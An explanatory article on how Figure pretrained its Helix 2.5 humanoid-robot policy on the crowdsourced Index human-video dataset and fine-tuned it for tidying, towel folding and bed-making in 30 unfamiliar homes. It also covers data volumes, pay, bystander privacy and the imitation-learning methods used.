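# How Figure trained Helix 2.5: pretraining on human video, then fine-tuning on household tasks

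## Why unfamiliar homes are hard for robots, and what came before Helix 2.5

Helix 2.5 is a neural network that controls Figure 03, a humanoid robot from the California company Figure. Figure announced it on 17 September 2026, with results from 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company had rented the homes, its founder Brett Adcock (2026) wrote on X that day. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds there, and finished the whole chore in 56% of trials. Before learning any of those chores, the network trained on Index, a very large collection of videos that people are paid to record of themselves doing housework and other jobs.

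Robots had folded towels and made beds before. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions friends of the writer who watched the footage and were unimpressed for that reason. The new part was the setting, 30 homes where Figure had recorded no training data.

### How a robot learns to fold a towel

In robotics, a policy is the trained network that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. When a robot folds a towel, the policy takes in camera images of the cloth, the current positions of the robot's joints and, on Figure 03, force readings from the fingertips. It outputs targets for the wrists, fingers and the rest of the body a moment later. In Figure's earlier models, this cycle repeats 200 times a second. Thousands of these small steps produce the fold, without any written rule about bringing one pair of corners over to the other.

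Figure's policies learn chores through imitation learning. Someone folds towels while a computer records the sensor readings at each instant, *o*, and the movement that followed, *a*. Training then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the average gap between the policy's output, π(*o*), and *a* across all the recordings. Figure's *Helix*, the post that introduced the first model in the series, describes a standard regression loss, which is an average of this kind. The calculation includes no reward for a neatly folded towel, whereas in reinforcement learning a program tries out movements, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well.

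Recordings often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while it records data from its own cameras and joints. These recordings fit the robot exactly because they come from its own body, but they are slow to gather, since each hour of data takes an hour of both an operator's and a robot's time. In 2025 Figure said that a single new behaviour required either hours of programming by a PhD-level expert or thousands of demonstrations.

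In pretraining, a network starts with random weights and trains on a large, varied dataset, of which towels may be a tiny part. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on a much smaller set of recordings, all of towel folding. Pretraining is meant to teach things that the towel recordings alone would teach badly, such as how cloth hangs from a hand or where a table ends. Helix 2.5's pretraining data shows human bodies, and it is not obvious in advance that what the network learns from human hands will carry over to a robot's.

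### What changes from one home to the next

Suppose all the towel recordings come from one laundry room with one table, so the hands come down to the same height in every successful fold. A policy can reproduce those recordings well by lowering the hands until they touch cloth, or by always lowering them to that height. Both approaches have the same training error, but only the first works on a lower table. Recording more towels at the same table doesn't help, because the height never changes. The policy can also come to depend on anything else that stays constant in the recordings, such as the lighting or the colour of the cloth against the table.

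Mistakes also build on each other. If a hand lands two centimetres off, it leaves the towel in a shape that isn't in the training data, so the policy's next output is less reliable and the towel drifts further from anything the policy was trained on. The first error tends to be small in the original room, but in a new one it can be large enough to ruin the fold.

The 30 test homes differed in many such ways at once, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of Figure's announcement. The towels varied in size and thickness, and the surfaces for folding them varied in height and friction. The beds differed in bedding fabric, height, frame and the free space around them. Living rooms had different furniture, floors and lighting, and toys of many shapes and materials. People adjust to these differences without noticing. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*,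 a long account from the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技), points out that nobody has to relearn how to make a bed just because it is higher than the last one.

A humanoid must also move around in cramped rooms, a difficulty that much research on generalisation avoids by arranging the surroundings to suit the robot. 腾讯科技 gives the examples of a robot arm at a table, which works within a fixed space, and a robot on wheels, which needs open floor to move and turn. A bedroom has neither a fixed workspace nor open floor. To make a bed, the robot must pull the duvet straight on one side, walk round the bed, perhaps through a narrow gap beside a wall, and take hold of another corner on the far side. It may also have to shift its body just to see better, which roboticists call active perception.

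In loco-manipulation, a robot walks and handles objects at the same time, and each task interferes with the other. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, lifting an object changes the robot's balance, and stepping forward changes what it can reach. Engineers have traditionally written separate controllers for the legs and arms, then joined them in a fixed sequence in which the robot walks, stops, steadies itself, reaches, grasps and walks again. Figure calls the handovers between controllers slow and brittle.

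Using one learned policy for everything removes the handovers but makes the robot more vulnerable to unfamiliar rooms. The cameras are mounted on the robot's body, so each movement changes the next image. When its model controlled only the upper body, Figure had already noted that moving the head and torso changes both what the robot sees and what it can reach, and that this feedback had historically caused instability. When the policy also controls the legs, a tight space beside the bed changes where the robot stands, which changes the camera angle and reach for every step that follows. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* lists further difficulties in living rooms, namely objects in unpredictable places, narrow paths between furniture, soft things that change shape, and actions that need both hands.

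One remedy is to record training data in the room where the robot will work. The recordings then include the same table, bed and gap beside the bed that the robot will encounter. If the policy has learned to rely on a coincidence in the data, it doesn't matter much, because the coincidence still holds in that room. But every new customer's home requires new data. Figure's systems depended on this remedy until Helix 2.5.

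### Helix and Helix 02

Adcock founded Figure in 2022, and its first humanoid appeared the next year (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). The next model, Figure 02, handled parts at a BMW factory in Spartanburg. Figure 03, from 2025, was designed more for home use.

*Helix* (2025), published on 20 February 2025, introduced Figure's first Helix model. It joined two networks that ran at different speeds. The slow network, System 2, was a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet that can connect a word like "towel" with what a towel looks like. It had 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and ran seven to nine times a second. From a camera image, the robot's posture and a conversational command, it produced a single list of numbers representing what the robot should do. The fast network, System 1, had 80 million parameters.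 It used that list and fresh images to produce movements 200 times a second for 35 joints and directions of motion in the fingers, wrists, torso and head.

Figure split the work between two networks because large vision-language models generalise well but run too slowly to catch a slipping object, while small control networks are quick but tend to handle only situations like those in their training recordings. The fast network issued between 22 and 29 commands for each update from the slow one. Figure trained the two together, using errors in the movements to adjust the slow network as well as the fast one. During training, it also fed them inputs from slightly different moments to match the delay between them on a real robot.

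The training data was about 500 hours of teleoperation from several robots and operators. To label the recordings with commands, Figure showed clips to another vision-language model and asked what instruction would have led to the action on screen. A single set of weights handled every behaviour, with no fine-tuning for separate tasks. Figure reported that its robots could pick up thousands of small household objects absent from training, and that one chose a toy cactus when asked for "the desert item". It gave no success rate with these claims. The claims also concern new objects, not new homes. This version of Helix controlled only the upper body, so it did not have to decide where to stand.

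Figure began using human video soon afterwards. *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units, to build a large pretraining dataset for humanoids. It also reported that robots could navigate cluttered spaces after training only on egocentric video, which is filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task. Navigation is a modest test of learning from people because a walking route looks much the same for a human and a humanoid, whereas folding a towel depends on exactly what the fingers do.

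Helix 02 followed in early 2026 (eWeek, *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*, 13 February 2026). It kept the slow and fast networks and extended the fast one, System 1, to control the whole body, including the legs. System 1 now also received images from cameras in the palms and signals from fingertip sensors that respond to as little as three grams of force. Figure also added System 0, a small network of 10 million parameters that runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance, contact and coordination. System 1 sets target positions for the joints, and System 0 converts them into motor commands.

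System 0 also learned from people, but much more narrowly than Helix 2.5 did. Figure took more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, converted it joint by joint to fit the robot's body, and used reinforcement learning in simulation to train the network to follow those motions without falling. Training ran in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments, with conditions varied randomly so that the network would also work on real hardware. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It learned how a body moves and keeps its balance from the human data, but nothing about household tasks such as handling towels.

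With all three systems in place, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen in one four-minute run of 61 actions, during which it closed a drawer with its hip. A little over a month later, Figure showed Helix 02 tidying a living room.

Figure built Helix 02 from a vision-language model, according to 박정환 and 腾讯科技, but started Helix 2.5 from random weights and pretrained it only on Index. Both accounts and Fox also report that Helix 02 learned its skills from data Figure had collected where the robot would operate. Figure's announcement of Helix 02 did not mention where the data came from. The kitchen run was a feat of whole-body control, but it is weak evidence of how well the same network would work in somebody else's kitchen.

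### What "zero-shot" means here

"Zero-shot" generally describes a model that handles something it has had no examples of, but Figure's announcements use the term for different things. For the first Helix, it mainly meant handling new objects. In Project Go-Big, it meant that the robots navigated after learning only from human video, with no robot data. For Helix 2.5, it means working in new homes and handling new objects.

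Figure collected no data in the 30 homes beforehand. It also kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the task-specific data, the recordings of each chore that it used for fine-tuning. According to 박정환, Figure obtained the test objects in advance, had an AI model look for overlaps with that data, and then had people review the result. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were those already in each home.

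Figure had already fine-tuned the network on tidying, folding and bed-making, using recordings from other places, so the chores themselves were not new to the robot. Adcock's description of the tests as "without any new training" is accurate if "new" means beyond that earlier fine-tuning. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) repeats the claim that the robot needed no data collection, fine-tuning or adaptation, which is true of the homes and objects but not of the chores. 爱范儿 overstates the result by writing that the robot met each home almost out of thin air.

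Towels and duvets in general were also not new to the network. The overlap check compared the test objects with the fine-tuning recordings, not with Index, which is a separate body of data. *Introducing Index* lists bed-making and laundry-folding among the tasks that people film for Figure, so the network had presumably been trained on a lot of video of people handling bedding before it was trained on any recordings of robots doing so.

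Figure fine-tuned the pretrained network separately for each of the three chores, so no single policy did all three. It saved each resulting set of weights as a checkpoint and tested that checkpoint, unchanged, in all 30 homes. Figure did not use the test results to choose the checkpoints. Using a separate policy for each chore makes Helix 2.5 narrower in this respect than the first Helix, which ran all its behaviours from one set of weights.

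## What the Index dataset contains and how it is collected

Index is the name of both a dataset and the phone app used to collect it. Helix 2.5 was pretrained only on this dataset. Paid contributors, whom Figure calls Creators, install the app, film themselves and upload the videos. Figure announced Index on 25 August 2026, about three weeks before Helix 2.5, and reserves the data for its own use.

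### From Brookfield's buildings to a phone app

Figure announced its first big programme for collecting human video, Project Go-Big, in September 2025. Language and vision models had improved through pretraining on huge collections of text and pictures, but Figure said robotics had no "YouTube for robot behaviors". It argued that footage of people could fill this gap for humanoids, because a humanoid's viewpoint and movements are similar to a person's.

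Brookfield Asset Management would supply places to film. Besides its homes, it had 500 million square feet of offices and 160 million square feet of logistics space. Brookfield was also investing in Figure, according to Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation*, a funding announcement from the same month. By then, Figure had begun filming in Brookfield properties. It described the collection as passive, which suggests that people went about their usual activities while a camera recorded their point of view. The footage was enough for the navigation result mentioned earlier, but Figure did not say how many hours or homes it covered.

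Figure also tried to buy recordings, but later said that vendors could not provide enough data, with enough variety, at the quality Helix required. It named no vendors and did not quantify the shortfall, so there is only Figure's word for this. The complaint about quantity is plausible, though, because demand has grown quickly. In *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* (张, 2026), 姚卯青 (Yao Maoqing), who runs the Chinese data supplier 觅蜂科技 (Mifeng), recalled that robotics companies mostly talked about datasets of around 10,000 hours in the first half of 2025. By the end of that year some had reached 200,000 hours, and in 2026 customers started asking for ten million.

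So Figure built its own system and released the app without publicity about four months before the August announcement. That would be late April, although 爱范儿 dates the release to May. In August, Figure renamed the app Index and launched it on Google Play and the App Store. Figure did not mention Brookfield in the announcement, and it is unclear whether the dataset includes any of the earlier footage.

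### Who films, and with what

Figure invites anyone to record real tasks in their own home or workplace. The household footage includes cooking, cleaning and laundry, while other videos come from logistics centres, restaurants, factories and offices. Figure's examples include cleaning out cat litter, changing oil and clearing restaurant tables. This breadth may matter commercially as well as technically. Yao told 张 that the market already has too much clothes-folding data, and that customers now want skilled work such as plumbing, car repair and hairdressing.

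Figure also collects video through visits by Creators. People can book a Creator through the app to help with chores, and Figure will also send one to a business. 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, adds that these hired workers film from their own point of view as they work. A worker who cleans for ten households can film ten homes, while someone filming alone may only ever film one. Figure did not state in the announcement what a visit costs or whether the worker films every visit.

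The sources describe the recording equipment less clearly than the tasks. 智东西 reports that all the footage is egocentric, so the camera has to be on the head or body if both hands are busy. In *Figure's Billion-Dollar Bet*, Koetsier writes that contributors often use body cameras and sensors, but he doesn't specify what the sensors measure. Figure mentioned only an app and video.

This gap matters because a robot policy has to output movements, and a video contains only pictures. When someone folds a towel, the cloth hides some of their fingers much of the time, and the image doesn't show how hard they are gripping. Some smaller research datasets avoid part of this problem by using a headset that tracks every finger joint in three dimensions during filming. Figure did not say in its Index announcement whether it measures hand positions during filming, estimates them from the video afterwards,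 or does without them.

张 concludes from Figure's public statements that Index consists mainly of plain video, and contrasts it with a crowdsourcing service that Yao's company launched in September. Contributors to that service wear a stereo camera for judging depth, wrist cameras for capturing the details of the hands, and sensors for touch and force. The equipment also records position to the millimetre. Each hour of this data gives a robot more information about what the hands did, but fewer people can take part. After a month of trials, the Chinese service had 20,000 registered users and 13,000 task submissions, while Index had over 16 million videos after four months. The counts don't measure quite the same thing, but the difference is large enough to show that Figure collects more data because it asks less of its contributors.

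### How much video arrives

By the time of the announcement, people in 108 countries had downloaded the app 264,000 times, and more than 44,000 of them were using it each week. Figure reported that 30 minutes of video arrived every second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so that comes to

86,400 × 0.5 hours = 43,200 hours of video a day,

or 4.9 years of footage, which agrees with the figure the company gives. Over a week it is 302,400 hours. Divided among 44,000 people, that is about seven hours each, or an hour a day. As an average this is believable for paid casual work, though some people probably film for far longer and many hardly at all. These are also hours of upload, before Figure has rejected anything.

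In early September, 爱范儿 reported 35 minutes of video a second, or 50,400 hours a day. Later that month, *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* (Koetsier, 2026) put weekly users at more than 115,000. If both figures are right, users had increased by about 160% from the earlier figures but video by only 17%, and the average had dropped from seven hours per user a week to about three. User growth would then be a poor guide to data growth, perhaps because newer users film less than early ones did, or because the 115,000 includes people who use the app to book a cleaner and never film anything.

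Figure did not say how many hours of video are in Index or in the part of it that trained Helix 2.5. A rough ceiling is about 5.3 million hours, the amount Index would have collected in four months if video had arrived at 30 minutes per second from the first day. The average video would then be 20 minutes long. The app must have started at a much lower rate, so the true total for August is lower, perhaps by a lot. The training set is presumably smaller still, since Figure discards some uploads and must have stopped adding new ones at some point before the home tests. Figure calls Index the largest useful robot training dataset in the world, but nobody outside the company can check this without a total.

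The company also wrote that it was on a path to "100x" and would spend over $1 billion on data and computing power within twelve months, but it did not say how it would divide the money. 爱范儿 interprets "100x" as a hundredfold increase in the scale of collection. If that is right, Index would receive 4.3 million hours a day, which would require about 4.4 million regular contributors at seven hours a week each.

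### How varied the video is

Many hours of data alone do little to prepare a robot for work in unfamiliar homes. 张 gives the example that picking up a cup ten thousand times in the same room is very different training from picking one up once in each of ten thousand kitchens, shops and warehouses.

Figure measures variety per 1,000 hours collected. On average, that much video contains:

| Counted item | Number per 1,000 hours | Average video for each |
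|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 373 | 2.7 hours |
| Objects that people handle | 1,146 | 52 minutes |
| Environments | 116 | 8.6 hours |

The number of environments is about what one would expect if most people film in a single place. At seven hours each, roughly 145 contributors film 1,000 hours in a week, and those hours cover 116 environments. Figure similarly writes that every new Creator brings an environment the dataset did not yet have.

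However, the ratio of environments to hours can't be scaled up indefinitely. A million hours would contain 116,000 environments only if each new batch of 1,000 hours came from new places, and a contributor who films in the same kitchen every evening for three months adds hours but no new environments. New tasks run out even sooner, because people in different homes mostly do the same chores. To keep adding variety, Figure needs new contributors, or workers who visit new homes, more than it needs longer hours from its current contributors.

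Figure did not publish its definitions, so an "environment" could be a room or a whole house. If it is a room, 116 environments might come from only 30 or 40 homes. Averages also hide any imbalance in the collection. A few kitchens could account for hundreds of hours while dozens of workshops appear for ten minutes each.

### From upload to training data

Figure puts each upload through five steps before using it.

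The first is filtering, in which automated filters check the technical, visual and semantic quality of the video. Figure did not define these terms, but presumably a damaged file would fail the technical check and a very dark picture would fail the visual one. A clear video of an empty room would presumably fail the semantic check because nobody in it is doing anything.

The next step is fraud review, in which human analysts audit samples from individual users and look for deliberate attempts to get past the filters. Paying for footage gives people a reason to cheat, for example by pretending to do a chore or submitting the same footage twice. Reviewing samples by user should help, since a video that looks fine by itself may look suspicious beside others from the same account.

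The third step removes duplicates. A program converts each segment of video into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that similar segments have similar lists. It then compares the new segment with the ones Figure has already accepted. Figure did not name its measure of similarity, but a common one for two embeddings *u* and *v* is

cosine similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

which equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and is close to 0 when they have little in common. If the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, Figure throws the new segment away. Someone who folds the same towels on the same table every evening will therefore find that less and less of their video gets through.

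A lax threshold for removing near-copies would let thousands of them through, but a strict one would discard useful video. For example, it would remove the twentieth recording of a fold even if the person's grip slipped and they recovered, which is something a robot needs to learn. Figure has not published the threshold or the proportion of video it removes.

The fourth step, rebalancing, changes the mix of the remaining data. Contributors choose a task when they submit a video. Figure checks how well the video matches that task and applies a quota to each task, so that the most convenient chores don't crowd out the rest. But one video labeled "folding laundry" might show socks on a bed, while another shows a sheet that takes two people to fold, so Figure also clusters videos by their embeddings and uses the clusters to balance differences that the task names miss.

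In the last step, Figure labels each recording with generated text captions at several levels of detail. Figure gave no example, but for bed-making the most general caption might be "make the bed", and a more detailed one might be "pull the duvet towards the pillows".

Figure gave no rejection rates, so 43,200 hours a day is only an upper limit on what reaches the training set. If Figure kept a tenth, it would add 4,320 hours a day, more than eight times the 500 hours of teleoperation used to train the first Helix model. An hour of human video is not equivalent to an hour of teleoperation, but the difference in quantity explains why Figure is willing to use footage of human bodies, which differ from its robot's.

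### How much of Index shows the tested chores

None of the three chores tested in the 30 homes (tidying toys, folding towels and making beds) makes up more than 1.90% of the Index pretraining data, 爱范儿 reports, so at least 94% of the data must show something else. This matters for interpreting the tests because, if half of Index showed people folding towels, a robot's success at folding towels would be weak evidence for the value of broad human experience.

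A small share of a very large dataset can still be a lot of video. If the dataset held a million hours, 1.90% would be 19,000 hours of a single chore, or 38 times as much as the first Helix model had for all its tasks. Recording that much would take one person six and a half years of folding towels for eight hours a day. Figure has not given the total, so the real number could be well above or below 19,000 hours, and 1.90% is a maximum, not the share of each chore.

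The percentage also depends on how Figure separates one task from another. Folding a shirt and folding a towel both involve finding an edge, pinching a corner and laying one half of the cloth over the other. If Figure counted towels separately from other laundry, the share of Index that shows people folding fabric could be considerably higher. Tidying toys raises the same issue because it resembles putting away almost any other object.

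The low percentage makes it unlikely that Index works simply as an enormous set of demonstrations of the three chores. It does not show how much of the benefit comes from the thousands of hours that may show those chores or similar ones, and how much from unrelated work such as changing oil. Separating the two would require pretraining another network on Index without any bed-making or folding.

### What contributors earn

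By late August Figure had paid its contributors $15 million. It gave no hourly rate in the announcement, and the totals allow only rough estimates. The average is 94 cents a video, or $2.85 per hour of uploaded video if contributors uploaded the maximum of 5.3 million hours. They uploaded fewer hours than that, so the true hourly average should be higher. It also depends on whether Figure pays for videos it rejects and whether the $15 million includes wages for home visits.

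Advertised rates for this kind of work have been higher. Davis (2025), in *AI Companies Will Pay to Watch You Cook and Clean. Here’s Why*, found offers of between $10 and $150 an hour in October 2025. At $10 per uploaded hour, Figure's $15 million would have bought 1.5 million hours. The average video would then have been under six minutes long, which is quite possible. At the upload rate of late August, however, the same pay would cost $432,000 a day and use up another $15 million in five weeks. Figure's promise to spend $1 billion on data and computing seems less extravagant given that rate of spending.

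Pay probably differs between countries, as it does in most online piecework, but Figure did not break down its contributors or payments by country. Some of the industry's demand has gone to low-wage places. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India to film* (Hadid, 2026) reports on men and women across India who earn money by recording their domestic work for robot developers.

The closest comparison to Figure's home visits is Shift, a service from the German company MicroAGI. Shift cleans customers' homes for free, and its workers film the whole job. A Free Press reporter who booked an afternoon of cleaning heard that the workers earn around $30 an hour. MicroAGI keeps some of the videos and sells others, whereas Figure collects only for its own use.

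Koetsier points out that contributors are training machines to do their own jobs. Figure is open about this, and ended its announcement of Index by saying that people come to clean your house today but a robot will eventually do everything. Someone who cleans for a living is paid now to film the work, and may later compete with a robot that learned from the video.

### Consent and bystanders

A video of someone making a bed may also show family photographs, medicine on the bedside table or a child who wanders in. At a café or in a warehouse, the camera also records customers and colleagues. The person filming has agreed to the recording, but the others may not know they are being filmed.

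Figure's published terms are general. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) took effect on 21 January, about three months before the app appeared, so it was not written for the collection of millions of home videos, and the app may have additional terms. The policy treats use of Figure's services as consent. It allows the company to collect photos, videos and other recordings "of you and/or of your environment", to use them for purposes including research and product development, and to share them with its service providers or with a company that buys Figure.

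Figure keeps personal data for as long as it considers necessary to provide its services or serve its business purposes, and may keep anonymised information for longer. People under 18 are not allowed to register, and Figure says it does not knowingly collect their data. This rule is easier to apply to account holders than to a child who appears in the background of a parent's video.

Residents of certain US states, including California and Texas, may have the right to see their data and have it deleted. The policy lists no equivalent rights for people in other countries, although Index has contributors in more than a hundred of them and many have privacy laws. The policy also has no instructions for bystanders. A flatmate who appears in a contributor's video would have to find out that the video exists, then identify themselves to Figure so that its staff could look for it.

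Home visits complicate consent because the worker is filming in someone else's home. The customer presumably accepted terms when booking, but other people who live there may not have. OECD's *Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning in Exchange for AI Training Data* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, cites concerns about privacy and future misuse of Shift's videos, even though the company reportedly anonymises personal data. One of the cleaners told The Free Press that software would blur faces. Blurring partly protects people's identities, but the home's layout and valuables stay visible.

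The five processing steps Figure described do not include blurring faces or removing personal details, though Figure may do this at another stage. When any company trains a network on personal video, deleting a recording afterward does not undo the changes it made to the network's weights. A contributor who withdrew a video today could keep it out of the next round of pretraining, but Helix 2.5 would not change.

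## The two training stages, step by step

Figure first pretrained Helix 2.5 from random weights in one long run on Index, then fine-tuned it separately for each of the three chores.

### One base, three policies

If θ stands for all the weights in the network, the recipe is:

θ(random) → θ(Index) → θ(toys)
θ(random) → θ(Index) → θ(towels)
θ(random) → θ(Index) → θ(beds)

The first arrow is the same pretraining run each time. The network starts with random weights, so its output has no useful relation to its input. Each training step measures the output error on a small batch of recordings and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Repeating this step many times on Index produces θ(Index), the shared base.

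Figure then trains a copy of the base, θ(Index), on towel recordings. For beds, it starts again from a fresh copy of θ(Index), so the bed-making policy has never trained on the towel recordings. A fourth chore would need only a new second stage, without repeating the long first one.

In the demonstration that 腾讯科技 describes, a robot does all three chores one after another in the same house. Between chores, a person or another program would have to swap one set of weights for the next, and the article doesn't explain how that was done. Without that swap, a robot that finds a towel on the floor while tidying toys can't start folding it, because folding uses a different set of weights.

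Separate policies make learning easier. A single network for all three chores has to infer which one to do, and training that improves its towel folding can make its bed-making worse.

Fine-tuning can overwrite what the network learned in pretraining. While the network trains on towels, only its error on towels counts, so forgetting how people change the oil in a car doesn't raise the error. That would be harmless, but the network could also forget how cloth behaves on unfamiliar tables and learn the quirks of the few tables in the towel recordings. Engineers usually limit this by making smaller changes to the weights, leaving some weights alone or mixing in some of the original data. The coverage of Helix 2.5 doesn't mention which of these, if any, Figure used.

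### The imitation objective

The standard objective for imitation learning is to minimise

L(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ log π_θ(*a*_{t:t+H} | *o*_t, *ℓ*_t),

where the sum runs over every recorded moment *t*, and:

- *N* is the number of moments in the training data.
- *o*_t is what the robot senses at moment *t*, mainly camera images.
- *ℓ*_t is the instruction in words, such as "fold the towel".
- *a*_{t:t+H} is the recorded series of actions from moment *t* to *H* steps later. At 200 steps a second, half a second of movement is about 100 steps.
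- π_θ(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) is the probability that the policy, with weights θ, gives to those actions when it has those images and that instruction.

Because of the minus sign, a lower value is better. If the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.5, that moment adds 0.69 to the sum, while a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Training therefore raises the probability of what the person or robot in the recording did.

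The regression loss in the first Helix is a special case. Suppose the policy outputs one best guess, μ, and treats the true action as normally distributed around it with a fixed spread σ. Then

−log π = ‖*a* − μ‖² / (2σ²) + a constant,

so making the recorded action more probable is the same as reducing the squared distance between the guess and the recording.

A single best guess works badly when there are two good answers. Suppose half the recordings begin with the towel's left corner and half with its right, each 20 cm from the middle. If the images don't show which corner comes first, the guess with the smallest squared error is in the middle, where there is no corner to hold.

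Newer policies often avoid this by representing a range of possible actions. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues use two such methods together in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. One divides movements into discrete tokens, much like words, and gives each a probability, so both corners can have a high probability. The other, flow matching, trains a small network to turn random noise into a plausible movement, and different noise can lead to different corners.

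The instruction *ℓ* matters less for Helix 2.5 than you would expect from the formula. If a policy only folds towels, its instruction can stay the same every time. The instruction then adds no information, and the policy has to get everything it needs from the images.

### Video contains no robot commands

A teleoperated robot records its commands, *a*, as it moves. A video from Index can supply images for *o* and captions for *ℓ*, but it doesn't include *a*, and the imitation objective can't be calculated without it.

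This is the hardest part of the embodiment gap, the set of differences in body, senses and movement between the person in the video and the robot. Other parts remain even if someone finds a good substitute for *a*. A person's hand looks different from a robot's and bends in different places. Helix 02 also used touch sensors and palm cameras. Plain video from a head-mounted camera includes neither touch data nor a view from the palm, so if Helix 2.5 kept those inputs, it may have had to learn to use them during fine-tuning.

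The humanoid's resemblance to a person, which Figure cited in *Project Go-Big*, makes the gap narrower than it would be for a wheeled robot with two-fingered grippers, but the video still contains no robot commands.

Early researchers mostly avoided the problem by using human video to train only the part of the network that processes images. Kareer and colleagues point out that this produces rich visual features but can't directly improve action prediction. Later methods used a substitute for *a*.

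### Estimating the pose of the hands and body

One substitute is an estimate of where the person's hands went. Kareer and colleagues had people wear head-mounted cameras and repeat each task many times with their hands in view so that software could track them. They also tried adding a camera to each wrist. They collected 14 hours of this video for four tasks, including three hours of clearing tables and five of sorting eggs.

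In this example, a person reaches for the corner of a towel and pinches it. The numbers are invented, and the person's head moves without turning, which keeps the arithmetic short.

1. **Track the camera.** Software compares successive frames to work out how the camera moved through the room, a technique called visual SLAM. Over half a second, the person leans in and the camera moves 8 cm forward and 3 cm down.
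2. **Find the hand.** Other software estimates the three-dimensional positions of 17 points on the hand, relative to the camera. At first the palm is 40 cm in front of the camera and 30 cm below it. Half a second later it is 44 cm in front and 35 cm below.
3. **Account for the head.** The hand moved 44 + 8 − 40 = 12 cm forward and 35 + 3 − 30 = 8 cm down. Without this step, the software would record a forward reach of only 4 cm, and a robot that copied it would stop 8 cm short of the towel.
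4. **Reduce the hand to one pose.** Points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger give the hand a single position and tilt. Suppose it turned 30 degrees, so that the palm now faces the table.
5. **Write the movement as an action.** The result is "12 cm forward, 8 cm down, turn 30 degrees", measured from the hand's starting pose. Because it describes a change, it doesn't depend on the person's height.
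6. **Train on it.** The first image and a caption go into the policy, and the estimated movement takes the place of *a*. If the policy outputs 9 cm forward and gets the rest right, the squared error is 3² = 9, and training shifts the weights to reduce it.

When a robot later produces such an action, its controller calculates which shoulder, elbow and wrist angles will bring the hand to the target. This calculation doesn't use the person's own joint angles, which are hard to estimate. Kareer and colleagues chose hand poses for this reason.

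The pinch is still missing, because the cloth hides the fingertips as they close. Kareer and colleagues found it too hard to estimate how open a hand is while it handles an object, so they left that out of the human data and relied on robot recordings to teach gripping. In the towel example, their policy would learn from the video where to bring the hand, but not when to close it or how hard.

The same omission appears in the numbers that make up each action. Their robot's actions have 16 numbers per step: six for the pose of each hand, one for each gripper and two for the movement of the base. The human version has 18, with six for each hand, six for the movement of the head and none for gripping. They use the head camera's path to approximate how a robot's base would have moved.

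Leaving out the grip matters less for a simple gripper, which opens and closes along one line, than for Figure 03's five-fingered hands. A towel corner is thin and bends away when touched, so an error of a centimetre at the fingertips can make them miss the cloth. A policy for Figure 03 must learn the finger movements for such a grasp from either very good hand tracking or the fine-tuning data.

Walking is a much easier case. In Project Go-Big, the network's navigation output was a velocity across the floor, described by three numbers (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate). Figure did not explain how it obtained them from the video, but the camera's path would be enough to calculate all three without tracking the fingers.

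Figure has already mapped whole-body human movement onto its robot to train System 0, the balance controller in Helix 02. Doing the same with Index would be harder because a camera on someone's head rarely shows much of that person's legs or back. Software would have to guess their posture from the camera's movement and whatever body parts come into view.

### Learning a code for what changed

The latent-action method does without hand tracking. It starts with two networks that train together. One, *E*, takes the current frame and a slightly later one, and compresses the difference into a short list of numbers, *z*. The other, *D*, takes the current frame and *z* and tries to reconstruct the later frame:

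*z* = *E*(*o*_t, *o*_{t+k}) and *ô*_{t+k} = *D*(*o*_t, *z*).

*k* is the gap between the two frames, and *ô* is the reconstruction. Training reduces the difference between the reconstruction and the real later frame. Since *z* is too short to hold a whole picture, it has to carry mostly what the current frame lacks, such as the hand's new position at the towel. The policy then learns to predict *z* from the current frame alone, with *z* in place of *a*. Finally, the network learns which commands go with which codes from a smaller set of robot recordings, which contain both images and commands.

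This method can use almost any video, including video where cloth hides the fingers. Its weakness is that *z* describes whatever changed, whether or not the person meant to change it. When someone wearing a head camera glances at the window, nearly every pixel changes. A cat crossing the bed may take up more of the code than the person's fingers. A human hand and a robot hand closing on the same corner may also produce different codes.

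NVIDIA used a similar method, FLARE, with GR00T N1.5, its 2025 model for humanoids. FLARE trains the network to match a compressed description of a future image, whereas a latent action describes the change between two images. Both provide a training target for video without commands. NVIDIA used a GoPro camera to film people handling new objects and combined the video with a few robot demonstrations. GR00T N1.5 succeeded with new objects 55% of the time after this training, compared with 15% without it.

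### Training on human and robot data together

Robot recordings can fill in what the human data lacks. Kareer and colleagues treated people as one more kind of robot, with the same training objective for both, and made each half of the fine-tuning data:

L = ½ L(human) + ½ L(robot).

This still requires pose estimation, because the human half needs estimated hand movements in place of *a*. The robot half contains real commands, including those for gripping.

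In their egg-sorting task, the robot recordings showed eggs being placed in cartons but not sorted. Only the human videos showed eggs being sorted by colour into different cartons. A policy trained on both could in principle learn to handle eggs from the robot data and to sort them from the human videos.

The human recordings also had text labels for each short step, and the network learned to write the next step before choosing a movement. This part of the training needs no commands, because "pick up the brown egg" applies equally to a person and a robot. The captions in Index could support similar training, although Figure hasn't said what role they have in training.

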